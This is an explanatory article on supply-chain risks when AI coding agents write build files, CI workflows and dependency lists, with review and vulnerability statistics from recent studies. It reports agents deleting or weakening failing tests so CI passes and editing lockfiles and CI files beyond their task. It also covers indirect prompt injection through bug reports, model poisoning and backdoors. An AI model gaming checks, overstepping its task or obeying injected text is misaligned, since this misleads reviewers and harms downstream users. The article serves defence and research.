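# AI agents that write build and environment configuration: supply-chain risks and defences

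## How software is built, and who inherits the configuration

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a person can read and edit. Other programs then turn that text into something a computer can install and run. This process is called the build, and its product, such as a program, package or container image, is called an artifact. A few files in the project, known as its build configuration, specify the outside software to download, the commands to run and the environment to run them in.

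People used to write build and environment configuration files by hand or copy them from an older project. Now AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps by editing files and running commands, write them too. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, agents in 2026 install packages, run tests and push changes on their own. Many developers leave automatic approval on, so the agent acts with all of the developer's permissions.

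Build configuration seldom stays where its author put it. Other projects copy it, build servers run it many times a day, and its settings affect the people who install the artifacts. Engineers call everything that receives the configuration or its output "downstream", and they call the whole chain from outside software to finished product the "software supply chain".

### One small project, file by file

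Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, explains its product with a web program, written in a few lines of Python, that answers every visitor with "Hello World". The program needs Flask, a free web framework. Flask is therefore a dependency, meaning outside software that a project downloads and uses. To put the program on a server by hand, someone has to install the dependencies, copy the code over and start it with the right parameters. Suppose a small team maintains this program on the code-hosting site GitHub and has added some browser features from JavaScript packages. The program's build configuration automates these manual steps.

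The build script holds the commands that assemble the program. For the JavaScript part, these are in `package.json`; other languages use a Makefile, a `setup.py` or something similar. A script runs with the permissions of whoever started the build, so on a laptop it can usually read whatever the developer can, including saved keys. If the team publishes its JavaScript code as a package, other people may inherit a script too, because a package can include install scripts that run on the machine of whoever installs it.

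Until recently npm, the main package manager and public registry for JavaScript, ran those install scripts automatically. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the end of that default in July 2026, with npm version 12. A project now has to approve the scripts it trusts, and the approvals go into `package.json`. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had explained a month earlier that the block also covers packages that have no install script but need native code compiled. The change is an improvement for downstream users, but it moves the decision into a file that agents edit. An agent whose install fails because an approval is missing may be able to add the approval itself.

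`package.json` also serves as the dependency list. Such lists often give a range of versions. Docker's example specifies `flask==3.0.*`, which accepts any release in the 3.0 series, so two builds of the same source a month apart can contain different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording which versions were installed. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, npm generates the file whenever it changes the installed packages or the dependency list. For each package, including the dependencies of dependencies, the file records the exact version, the address it came from and usually a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the contents that in practice changes if any part of them changes. A line that fixes a dependency to one version or one hash is called a pin, so a lockfile is in effect a list of pins.

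A package manager reads the lockfile and fetches the packages it names. The lockfile itself contains no commands, but the fetched code runs with the permissions of the build or of the finished program. The team commits the lockfile to its repository so that colleagues, build servers and deployments all install the same versions. The lockfile guarantees only that the versions match, so if it records a bad one, everyone installs it.

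The next file is the Dockerfile, a text file that defines a container image, which is a packaged environment in which software runs. Docker builds the image by working through the file from top to bottom. In the example, the first instruction names a base image, `ubuntu:22.04`, which is a ready-made Linux environment. Two more instructions run commands inside it, one to install Python and one to install Flask. Docker then copies the program in, sets a variable so that Flask can find it, records the network port and stores the command that will start the program. Docker adds each instruction's changes as a layer on top of the previous one. The build commands run on a developer's computer or a build server. Inside the container, they run as administrator unless the base image or the Dockerfile names another user.

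Anyone can use the finished image as the base of their own. Docker's *Building best practices* compares an image to a snapshot that includes its base image and every library present at that moment, so the next builder inherits all of it. A parent image can also contain an `ONBUILD` instruction, which holds a command that Docker runs in every child build before any of the child's own commands. The label `22.04` is a tag, which the publisher can later point at a different image, whereas a digest is the hash of one particular image and always refers to it. Docker recommends digests for integrity but warns that they are tedious to look up and that a project using them stops getting security fixes automatically.

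A continuous integration (CI) workflow file tells a server how to build, test and release each change automatically. Many of its steps call "actions", prewritten components often kept in strangers' repositories. Each run on GitHub has a token, a temporary key to the repository, whose permissions can be set in the workflow file. GitHub warns that an action can use this token even if the workflow never passes it to the action. A repository may also store secrets, such as passwords for cloud accounts. According to GitHub's *Secure use* guidance, a single compromised action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository, and might be able to write to the repository too.

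A workflow can also hold the power to publish. Since July 2025, teams have been able to configure an npm package to accept releases from a particular workflow, which authenticates with short-lived credentials. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes how this removes the need for stored tokens that someone could steal. However, it also means that a change to the workflow file can change what is published under the package's name. A package can have up to ten such publishers, according to npm's *Trusted publishers* documentation. Publishers set up since 3 September 2026 use staged publishing by default, in which a release waits until a person approves it with a second login factor. Teams can also allow direct publishing, and older configurations keep working as before.

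A project can use another project's workflow without copying it. GitHub's *Reusable workflows* documentation describes how one line in a caller's file can run another repository's entire workflow as though it were part of the caller. These calls can nest up to ten levels deep, according to GitHub's *Creating a reusable workflow*. Within one organisation, a caller can use a single keyword to pass all its secrets to the workflow it calls. However, the token's permissions can shrink but never grow along the chain, and secrets reach only the directly called workflow unless it passes them on.

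The newest kind of file contains instructions for the agent itself. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one open format for these files, AGENTS.md. It is ordinary text with no required fields, and typically covers how to install the dependencies, which tests to run and what style to follow. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) adds to this list which files need special handling and what must be true before a change counts as complete. No compiler or server executes this text, but its effect is close to that of a script. If the file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them and fix any failures before it finishes, using whatever permissions the developer has granted. The file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over the others, and what the developer types overrides them all.

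Everyone who later opens the repository with a compatible agent inherits these instructions. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan argue that teams should vet them as carefully as outside libraries. Agents can also write instruction files, so one session can steer the next. OWASP therefore advises against letting an agent change its own instruction files without a developer's explicit approval.

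### How build configuration differs from ordinary code

Build configuration acts before the program runs, whereas a line in the Hello World program does something only when someone starts the program and the computer reaches that line. Rust's *Build Scripts* documentation describes the plainest case, in which the language's build tool compiles and runs a package's build script before it compiles anything else in the package. Tests of the finished program therefore come too late to prevent whatever the script did. The script can act on a machine where nobody ever uses the program, or where the program then fails to compile. If the script leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, those tests would find nothing.

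These files also run in privileged places. OWASP asks for extra scrutiny of package scripts, workflow files, Dockerfiles and Makefiles because changes to them take effect automatically in settings that other systems trust. Gumbley and Ryan point out that developers also need elevated rights to do their work, so malicious code that reaches their machines can spread a long way.

Many teams also copy configuration by starting a new service from a template repository, which gives them a working Dockerfile and workflow on the first day. GitHub's *Creating a repository from a template* notes that the new repository begins with a single commit (one recorded change) and that its history has no connection to the template's. Someone who finds an odd line in the copy cannot use its history to see who wrote the line or why, and the template's maintainers cannot merge a correction into the copies. A fork,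 GitHub's other way of duplicating a project, keeps the full history.

### Four questions about leverage

Supply-chain leverage is the influence that one change gives its author over software that belongs to others. Four questions measure it:

- How many systems does the change reach?
- What permissions does it run with?
- How long does it last?
- How hard is it to see?

In a harmless example with invented numbers, an agent edits a shared CI workflow template, adding one line that prints the date in the build log. Forty services call the template by the name of its main branch, and each builds ten times a day. The new line therefore runs 400 times a day, compared with ten if it were in one service's own workflow.

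The count alone is a poor measure of harm, which also depends on permissions. Printing the date needs no permissions and is harmless however often it runs. But it runs inside jobs that may hold tokens and secrets, and any other line in the same place would run there too. If that line misused a publishing credential, one of the 400 runs could be enough to cause harm.

How long the line lasts depends on how the services use the template. When they call it by branch name, deleting the line from the template removes it from every later build. If the 40 teams had instead copied a template that already contained the line, it would have to be found and deleted in 40 places. Its effects can also continue after it is deleted. GitHub's own build servers start each job in a clean virtual machine, but a server that a team runs itself can stay compromised after the job ends. Images and packages from earlier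 builds remain in circulation. In the extreme case, a trusting-trust attack, a tampered build tool reinserts the tampering into new copies of itself even when they are built from clean source.

The change appears once, in the template's repository, and nowhere in the histories of the 40 services. If the services had pinned the template to a commit hash, the line would not have run in any of them until that service's team updated its pin, which would have created 40 opportunities to review the change. It is less certain that anyone would have looked. OWASP says that agents routinely edit lockfiles and CI files outside their assigned task, and that reviewers miss these edits because they concentrate on the requested change. It ranks this as the most common review failure when working with agents, but gives no figures. Researchers have separately measured how often people review such changes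 at all.

### Four ways an agent comes to write a harmful line

The agent can make a mistake, be manipulated by text it reads, run on a model that someone tampered with before the developer first used it, or pursue a goal of its own. The last three come from NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards agency. Elsewhere NIST describes the final category more broadly, as actions that harm security even without an adversary's input, which would also cover mistakes. The two are still worth separating, because an agent that makes a mistake is not trying to get past a check.

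According to OWASP, typical mistakes are package names that do not exist, which attackers then register, and versions that were current when the model was trained but now have known weaknesses. Automatically checking names and versions against a package registry or vulnerability database can catch many of these mistakes. But thousands of developers may use the same model, and it could make the same mistake for many of them.

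Attackers usually manipulate an agent through indirect prompt injection. They put instructions into text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains a hidden request to weaken a security setting. README files, error messages and release notes can also contain such instructions. The attacker doesn't need access to the project's code, only to something the agent reads. The natural response is to limit what the agent reads and what it may do.

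Limiting what an agent reads helps much less when the fault is already in the model. An attacker can plant bad examples in the training data (data poisoning), or someone can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. NIST's request groups poisoning with prompt injection and lists backdoors separately. Grouping threats by timing is more useful to a team choosing defences, because poisoning and backdoors both happen before the team first uses the agent and may affect every other team that uses the same model.

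In the remaining case, a model that has not been tampered with and has read nothing hostile still writes a harmful line. NIST mentions misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of a task but defeats its purpose. OWASP reports a mild version, in which agents delete or weaken failing tests so that CI passes. It is debatable whether such an agent is pursuing a goal or just making a bad mistake, because the developer did ask for passing tests. In the stronger version, an agent alters a build for an aim nobody gave it. Neither screening its inputs nor proving that the model is untampered would prevent that. The cause also may not be clear from the file. A workflow that calls an outside action by a movable tag instead of a safer commit hash looks the same whichever of the four causes produced it.

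## What agents change in build configuration, and how often people review it

On GitHub, people and agents usually propose a change by opening a pull request, which shows the edited lines and lets others comment before someone merges the change into the project. OWASP warns that reviewers overlook configuration edits, a version of the broader complaint that people approve whatever an agent sends them without checking it. Published measurements support some of this. Many agent pull requests are merged without any visible reaction from a second person, and in one dataset this was about three times as common as for similar human pull requests. There is much less evidence that people approve build configuration more readily than other code. In the larger of the two datasets that allow a test, they reviewed build configuration slightly more.

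Most of the figures come from AIDev, a public collection of more than 930,000 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Researchers often use a subset of about 33,600 from the more popular projects, so several of the studies below cover some of the same pull requests and their results are not independent. AIDev identifies agents' work by their accounts and signatures, so it mostly misses work that a developer did with an agent and submitted without a label.

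### Which files agents change

Build configuration is a small part of what agents edit. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) counted 711,923 file changes by agents, of which 3.25% were to YAML files. YAML is a plain-text format used for most CI workflows and many other settings. Only a third of the YAML changes concerned CI, or about 1.1% of all file changes. The paper's abstract gives 3.25% as the CI share, which is too high. The share of pull requests that touched a CI file was larger, at 7% (2,383 of 33,580). Nearly all of these edits were for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service.

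Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, used a wider category that also includes container files, automation scripts and the templates that set up cloud servers. About 4.5% of merged agent pull requests changed application code and this kind of infrastructure together, compared with 3.3% of human pull requests. Another 4% to 5% of merged agent pull requests changed infrastructure alone. CI files appeared in more than 70% of the agents' combined changes and container files in fewer than 20%. The category excludes dependency lists, because the study classifies `package.json` as application configuration or maintenance and lockfiles as maintenance. Its review figures therefore provide little information about dependency edits.

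The shares are small, but the numbers have grown quickly. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure as code, the files that tools such as Terraform use to create servers, networks and access rights. Agents contributed to fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and to 8,057 in May 2026, 23% of that month's total. Unlike AIDev, this count includes pull requests that a developer opened under their own name if a commit carried an agent's signature. Such pull requests now far outnumber those openly labelled as an agent's work.

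Agents' infrastructure changes are also larger than humans', so reviewers usually have more to read. The median was 302 lines when the agent's involvement showed only in the commits and 247 when the pull request was openly an agent's, compared with 71 for humans. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found the reverse for merged pull requests of all kinds, with human ones larger and touching more files. Barrak and colleagues' data are more recent and cover only infrastructure changes, so it is hard to tell whether newer agents or the type of file expl​ain the difference.

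Some reviewers presumably read the description and skim the rest. Ogenrwot and Businge used several measures of textual similarity to compare descriptions with the changed lines, and found that agents' descriptions matched at least as well as people's. This is mildly reassuring about typical changes, but a description could omit a single workflow line that makes the build unsafe and the similarity score for the whole change would barely drop.

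### Flaws in agent-written build files

In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) examined build scripts directly. They searched AIDev for pull requests that changed files for four common build tools (Maven, Gradle, CMake and Make) and removed false matches by hand, which left 387 pull requests and 945 files. They then analysed each file as it was before and after the agent's change, using Sniffer, a program that detects patterns that tend to cause trouble later, such as a password written into the script or a dependency without a fixed version.

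Sniffer found no flaw before or after the change in 824 of the 945 files. Agents introduced flaws in 66 files and improved 31, and the existing flaws remained in the other 24. The researchers read 100 of the 824 files themselves and found that most of the edits were simple, such as a new version number, and unlikely to add or remove a flaw, so the high share of files without flaws is less impressive than it looks.

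The 66 files gained 364 flaws between them, or five to six each. The most common was a wildcard, an open-ended version range, with 97 cases. Missing error handling came next with 63, followed by 60 deprecated dependencies. Only five were hardcoded credentials. For downstream users the wildcards probably matter most, because they leave the choice of code to whoever publishes the next release. (How often agents pick versions with known vulnerabilities is a separate question.)

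The agents introduced flaws at very different rates. Copilot introduced 226 across 266 files, while Codex introduced 53 across 326. Claude Code introduced none across three files, which is far too few to judge the tool.

This study's biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison, so it can't show whether agents write worse build files than people do. Barrak and colleagues made such a comparison for a different kind of file, Terraform configuration. They paired each agent pull request that changed Terraform files with a human one from the same repository, opened at most 90 days apart. In the 2,645 pairs that concerned Amazon's cloud, 10.4% of the agents' changes introduced at least one flaw, against 10.3% of the humans'. These flaws were wasteful or fragile setups, such as oversized servers, not security holes. The researchers separately checked for changes that widened someone's access rights.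 The estimates were 14.2% for agents working under a developer's name and 9.8% for humans, but they were too uncertain to establish a difference.

Research on ordinary code has found similar results. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests in Python projects with the same number of human ones and found that the agents' were about as likely to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely. Ghaleb examined 99,930 workflow runs and found a build success rate of 75.6% for pull requests that changed CI files and 74.9% for the rest. The edited workflows generally ran, but a workflow edit can alter the checks it has to pass, so success is weaker evidence here than for application code.

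None of this suggests that agents are unusually careless with build files on average. But a single bad line can reach many systems, so even though bad lines are rare, it matters whether anyone reviews them.

### What merge rates show about scrutiny

Maintainers merged 238 (61.4%) of the 387 pull requests that Ghammam and Almukhtar studied. They merged most of these right after the automated checks passed, without edits, and reviewers often wrote only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Ghammam and Almukhtar take this to mean that developers trust agents with build files. Reviewers may also have been in a hurry, or there may have been little to edit, which would fit the simple changes the researchers found when they read the files.

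Maintainers did not merge the other 149 pull requests. Ghaleb found that they merged 67.8% of agent pull requests with CI changes, compared with 71.8% of those without. For Codex, the merge rate was lower for pull requests with CI changes, but for Copilot and Devin it was higher.

Barrak and colleagues found something similar for infrastructure as code. Within the same repository, projects merged agents' work that developers submitted under their own names 4.0 percentage points less often than human pull requests, and openly labelled agent work 10.4 points less often. Across all repositories, projects merged the unlabelled agent work more often than human pull requests (87.4% against 78.9%), but developers tend to use agents this way in repositories that merge most of what they receive from anyone. If people were approving agents' infrastructure changes in particular without scrutiny, projects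 would probably merge them more often than human ones in the same repository. Merge rates are an indirect measure of scrutiny, however, since a project can merge a change after careful reading or after none.

### Silent merges

A more direct measure of review is the rate of silent merges, where a pull request is merged with no comment or review from anyone but its author. The measured rate depends heavily on which agents a dataset contains and what counts as a review.

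*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories, merged or not. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23%, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of agent pull requests. The number of comments from people varied widely by tool, averaging 1.31 per pull request for Copilot and 0.05 for Codex.

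Neither of these results is specific to build configuration. Soualhi and Suleiman tried to isolate it by asking whether people treat an agent's pull request differently when it changes infrastructure as well as application code. They used two datasets, both limited to repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The larger is a newer version of AIDev, with 21,855 usable agent pull requests. The smaller, MOSAIC-3M, has 2,570 from agents and 2,574 from humans. All of these pull requests date from June and July 2025 and had been merged by the end of August.

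Changes that touch infrastructure also tend to touch more files, and bigger changes take longer to review, so a raw comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched each combined pull request with a similar one that changed application code but not infrastructure. Both had to come from the same agent, sit in the same broad part of a codebase, use the same family of programming languages, change a similar number of application files, and either both include tests or both leave them out. This produced 687 pairs in the larger dataset and 80 in the smaller. About a third of the combined pull requests had no close enough match, many because they were very large, and were excluded. The researchers then built 79 pairs of human pull requests in the same way.

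A merge counted as silent only if nobody other than the author and bots commented on it. The table gives the share of merges that were silent in each group.

| Who wrote the pull requests | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, larger dataset (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, smaller dataset (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Humans, smaller dataset (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

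The two agent rows show opposite results for infrastructure. In the larger dataset, a silent merge was less likely when a pull request touched infrastructure, and the share with a formal review rose from 47.5% to 53.1%. In the smaller one, a silent merge was more likely and the share with a formal review fell from 52.5% to 36.2%. The larger dataset's result is better supported (p = 0.015). The rise in silent merges in the smaller dataset amounts to 11 pull requests (45 out of 80 instead of 34), and its p-value of 0.052 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Soualhi and Suleiman describe oversight of these changes as volatile, but it seems at least as likely that the smaller sample is noisy or that the two datasets contain different kinds of projects.

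The larger dataset is missing 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests because GitHub's interface often fails to return the list of changed files for very large pull requests. The dataset's results are therefore mostly about the other agents.

The results for time to merge are also mixed. In the larger dataset, pull requests that changed a CI file took 3.8 times as long to merge, which suggests that reviewers were not simply rubber-stamping them. Changes to container files made no clear difference. The smaller dataset showed no overall delay from infrastructure changes.

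#### Agents compared with humans

The difference between agents and humans is much clearer than the effect of including infrastructure changes. In the smaller dataset, 56.2% of the agents' combined changes merged silently, compared with 19.0% of the humans'. Even with only about 80 changes in each group, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But much of it also appears in changes to application code alone, where the figures were 42.5% for agents and 21.5% for humans. The larger dataset has no human pull requests to compare with its 43.1%.

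One explanation is that project owners use agents to speed up their own work and see no need to ask anyone else. Soualhi and Suleiman tested this by looking only at 2,232 pull requests from people with no formal role in the project. Humans' pull requests received an outside review 82.7% of the time and agents' 63.6%, a gap of 19 percentage points. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, they estimated that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. Odds are the chance of review divided by the chance of no review, so this does not mean 63.7% fewer reviews. These figures cover pull requests of every kind, and the study gives no separate figure for outsiders who change infrastructure.

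This test may not fully rule out the explanation, because some agents open pull requests from their own accounts. Such an account can have no formal role in a project even when a maintainer assigned the task, so some of the "outsiders" could be agents working for maintainers.

Differences between repositories are another problem, because the matching did not require the agents' and humans' pull requests to come from the same projects. Barrak and colleagues' merge rates show that such differences can reverse a result. When Duma and colleagues restricted one comparison to repositories that had both kinds of pull request, the gap almost disappeared, with people visibly taking part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. This comparison included rejected pull requests and didn't adjust for size, so it doesn't directly contradict Soualhi and Suleiman. It does suggest that part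 of the difference comes from where people use agents.

The content of people's comments differed more. In those shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to try again is paying some attention, but may not have read the configuration closely.

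#### What a silent merge does not prove

Duma and colleagues note that their figures may miss some reviews, because a maintainer can inspect a pull request without leaving a comment. Their data did not distinguish these silent approvals from merges nobody reviewed, so they counted both as no review. Developers may also have discussed a change in a chat or call that left no record on GitHub.

When a developer submits a change that an agent wrote, they may have checked every line before opening the pull request. The data list the developer as the author and don't count this check as review, even though a change written and merged by one person alone gets no such second look. Barrak and colleagues found indirect evidence that this step matters. Projects merged Copilot's infrastructure work 86.6% of the time when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request itself.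 Developers may be filtering out bad changes first, or projects may trust a colleague's name more.

Merge times don't show whether anyone read the changes either. The agents' silent merges of combined changes took a median of about half an hour in both datasets. More than half of the matched changes touched just one infrastructure file, which someone could read properly in a few minutes. But a developer who looked only at whether the checks had passed could also have taken half an hour to merge.

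The measure can also overstate review, because a comment such as "LGTM" or "thanks" counts as human participation whether or not the person read anything. The rate of silent merges is best treated as an upper limit on how often nobody but the author looked at the change, and the rate of visible reviews as an upper limit on how often someone else looked carefully.

The data may also be out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025 and developers may have become more trusting or more wary of them. Barrak and colleagues' figures run to May 2026, but they cover Terraform and similar tools, not Dockerfiles or CI workflows, and they show whether projects merged a change, not whether anyone reviewed it.

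### Reviewers' workload

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

The respondents said they wanted a change to have a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing CI checks and a person who would be responsible for the code afterwards. If these were missing, they were more likely to postpone the review or reject the change. These are self-reports, however, and some people were invited because they had left review comments on projects that use agents, so developers who merge without commenting are probably underrepresented.

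*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records of what reviewers did at one software company. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

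The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled the extra demand by approving roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically.

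This is the best evidence so far for something like rubber-stamping, but the cause appears to be workload more than AI authorship. When He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. If workload is also the cause elsewhere, agents can reduce scrutiny even of build files that people wrote, by adding to the number of pull requests waiting for review.

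He and colleagues' estimates come from a single, unusual company. It set no limit on spending for AI tools and had a public target to meet, so they treat the estimates as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. They also did not separate build configuration from other code, and reviewers might still review a release workflow carefully even when they approve everything else at a glance.

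Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But both measures depend on someone noticing a fault soon after the merge, so they would miss a wildcard version or an overly broad permission that stays in a build file for months without breaking anything.

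## Choosing dependencies: versions, pins and invented package names

A wildcard version takes effect only when a package manager next has to choose a release. The rules for that choice determine how much other people can change a project without editing its files.

### From a dependency line to downloaded code

Package managers such as npm, or pip for Python, work in roughly the same way. For each line of the dependency list, which gives a package name and usually a rule about versions, the package manager looks up the name in a registry (PyPI is the main public one for Python). It normally picks the newest version that fits the rule, then repeats the process for that release's own dependencies until every name has a version. Then it downloads the files, checks them against any recorded hashes, unpacks them and runs whatever install scripts the project allows. If the project has a lockfile,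 the package manager can skip choosing versions and fetch exactly what the file lists.

Nobody has to approve a new release before a package manager can select it. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, notes that anything published on npm or PyPI can be installed worldwide within seconds.

The Hello World program needs Flask. In a made-up release history, the newest Flask is 3.0.2, and over the next year its maintainers publish 3.0.3 (a bug fix), 3.1.0 (a new feature) and 4.0.0 (changes to how existing features work). The team has no lockfile and never edits its dependency list.

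| What the line allows | Example | Installed today | Installed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any version (a wildcard) | `flask` | 3.0.2 | 4.0.0 |
| A range | `flask==3.0.*` | 3.0.2 | 3.0.3 |
| One exact version | `flask==3.0.2` | 3.0.2 | 3.0.2 |
| One exact version with a hash | `flask==3.0.2` plus the file's hash | 3.0.2 | 3.0.2, or an error if the file has changed |

The range relies on semantic versioning, a convention in which the first number changes when an update may break existing code, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs. JavaScript projects write such ranges with symbols. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives the examples `^1.0.0`, which accepts any later release in the 1 series, and `~2.2.0`, which accepts any later release in the 2.2 series. The publisher picks the numbers, so an attacker who has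 taken over a package can label a malicious release as a bug fix. Honest publishers also mislabel releases by mistake. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites research that found breaking changes in supposedly compatible releases, and other work showing that most dependency lines use ranges that accept such releases automatically.

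Pinning an exact version still requires some trust in the registry, which could be compromised or be a private copy that someone has altered. If the team also pins a hash, the install fails when the file differs from the one they originally used. A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe.

Pinning Flask doesn't pin the packages Flask needs. Flask accepts any recent enough version of the Werkzeug library, so two installs of `flask==3.0.2` can still contain different code. A lockfile fixes those versions too for the project that owns it. But npm ignores the lockfiles of the packages it installs, so a published library's users get whatever versions its dependency ranges allow, which may differ from the ones the team tested. A loose range in a popular library therefore affects many more projects than one in an application.

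### The cost of strict pins

If Flask 3.0.3 fixes a security hole in 3.0.2, the team with the range gets the fix at its next build, while the team with the exact pin keeps the hole until somebody edits the line, which can take a long time. In the research that Tanaka and colleagues review, many developers did not know about security warnings for their dependencies or were reluctant to act on them, and out-of-date dependencies were associated with higher security risk. One of those studies lists both overly strict pins and wildcards as warning signs.

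The usual compromise is to keep the pins and let a bot propose updates. Dependabot, GitHub's bot, opens a pull request when a new version appears, so somebody can review a change that would otherwise be silent. But reviewers already have more pull requests than they used to. In an early study of such tools, projects that received automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but merged only about a third of the requests. Other projects skip the review. A later study found that external automation merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. In those cases, a pin may delay a bad release by little more than the time the tests take to run.

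### Which versions agents choose

Agents now make many of these version choices themselves. *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes from the popular projects in AIDev, 53,277 made by agents and 63,785 by humans. The changes covered seven package ecosystems, and 71.8% were in npm. For each added or updated dependency, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a known vulnerability. They counted only vulnerabilities disclosed before the pull request, so its author could in principle have known about them.

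| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Share of those with a patched version | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Existing vulnerable dependencies fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect on vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

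Fixing the vulnerable versions that agents chose required a major upgrade almost three times as often as fixing those that humans chose. A major upgrade changes the first number in the version and may force the team to rewrite some of its own code. Agents may be recalling old versions from their training data, but the study did not test this explanation. However, 23.3% of the vulnerabilities that humans introduced were critical, compared with 12.0% for agents.

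Singla and colleagues warn that the agents and humans may have had different tasks, and they treat the human figures as context rather than a formal comparison. The size of the pull requests offers some evidence of this difference. Typical pull requests were similar in size, but the largest quarter of human ones each removed at least 232 lines, compared with 65 for agents, so some of the humans may have been doing big clean-ups.

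The warning matters most for the net effect. Relative to the number of changes each group made, about two-thirds of the gap comes from humans fixing more old vulnerabilities, and a third from agents choosing worse versions. A developer assigned to clear security alerts will fix many old vulnerabilities, whereas an agent asked to add a login page has no particular reason to. The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% is less affected by this, but it also mixes different projects and tasks, and the agents are from 2025. It is reasonable to conclude that those agents often failed to check for known vulnerabilities, but it is unclear whether they did worse than a person would have on the same task.

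The study also covers only direct dependencies and does not show whether the vulnerable part of a package was used. Most of the 924 choices probably harmed nobody, but they were avoidable because the warnings were public and a safe version usually existed.

### Invented package names

Models sometimes name packages that do not exist, which researchers call package hallucination. Usually the install fails, but an attacker who guesses the name can register it first and fill the package with malicious code. Anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, in a conversation described in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025).

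In an early demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless Python package called `huggingface-cli` after noticing that models kept recommending that name instead of the real package's. It received 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some of those downloads may have come from mirrors and scanners, which routinely fetch new packages.

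#### How often it happens

The main measurement of how often models invent package names is now mostly of historical interest. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* reported that 58% of invented names came up more than once in ten runs, which helps attackers choose which names to register.

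Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five models released since October 2025. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier at 4.8%. These figures come from a revised version of the study, which checked every name against the live registries. Earlier versions gave 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct code as wrong when a Python package's import name differs from its install name.

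All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could in principle reach users of several companies' models. The registries block some of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list could be registered despite PyPI's list of prohibited names and its naming rules.

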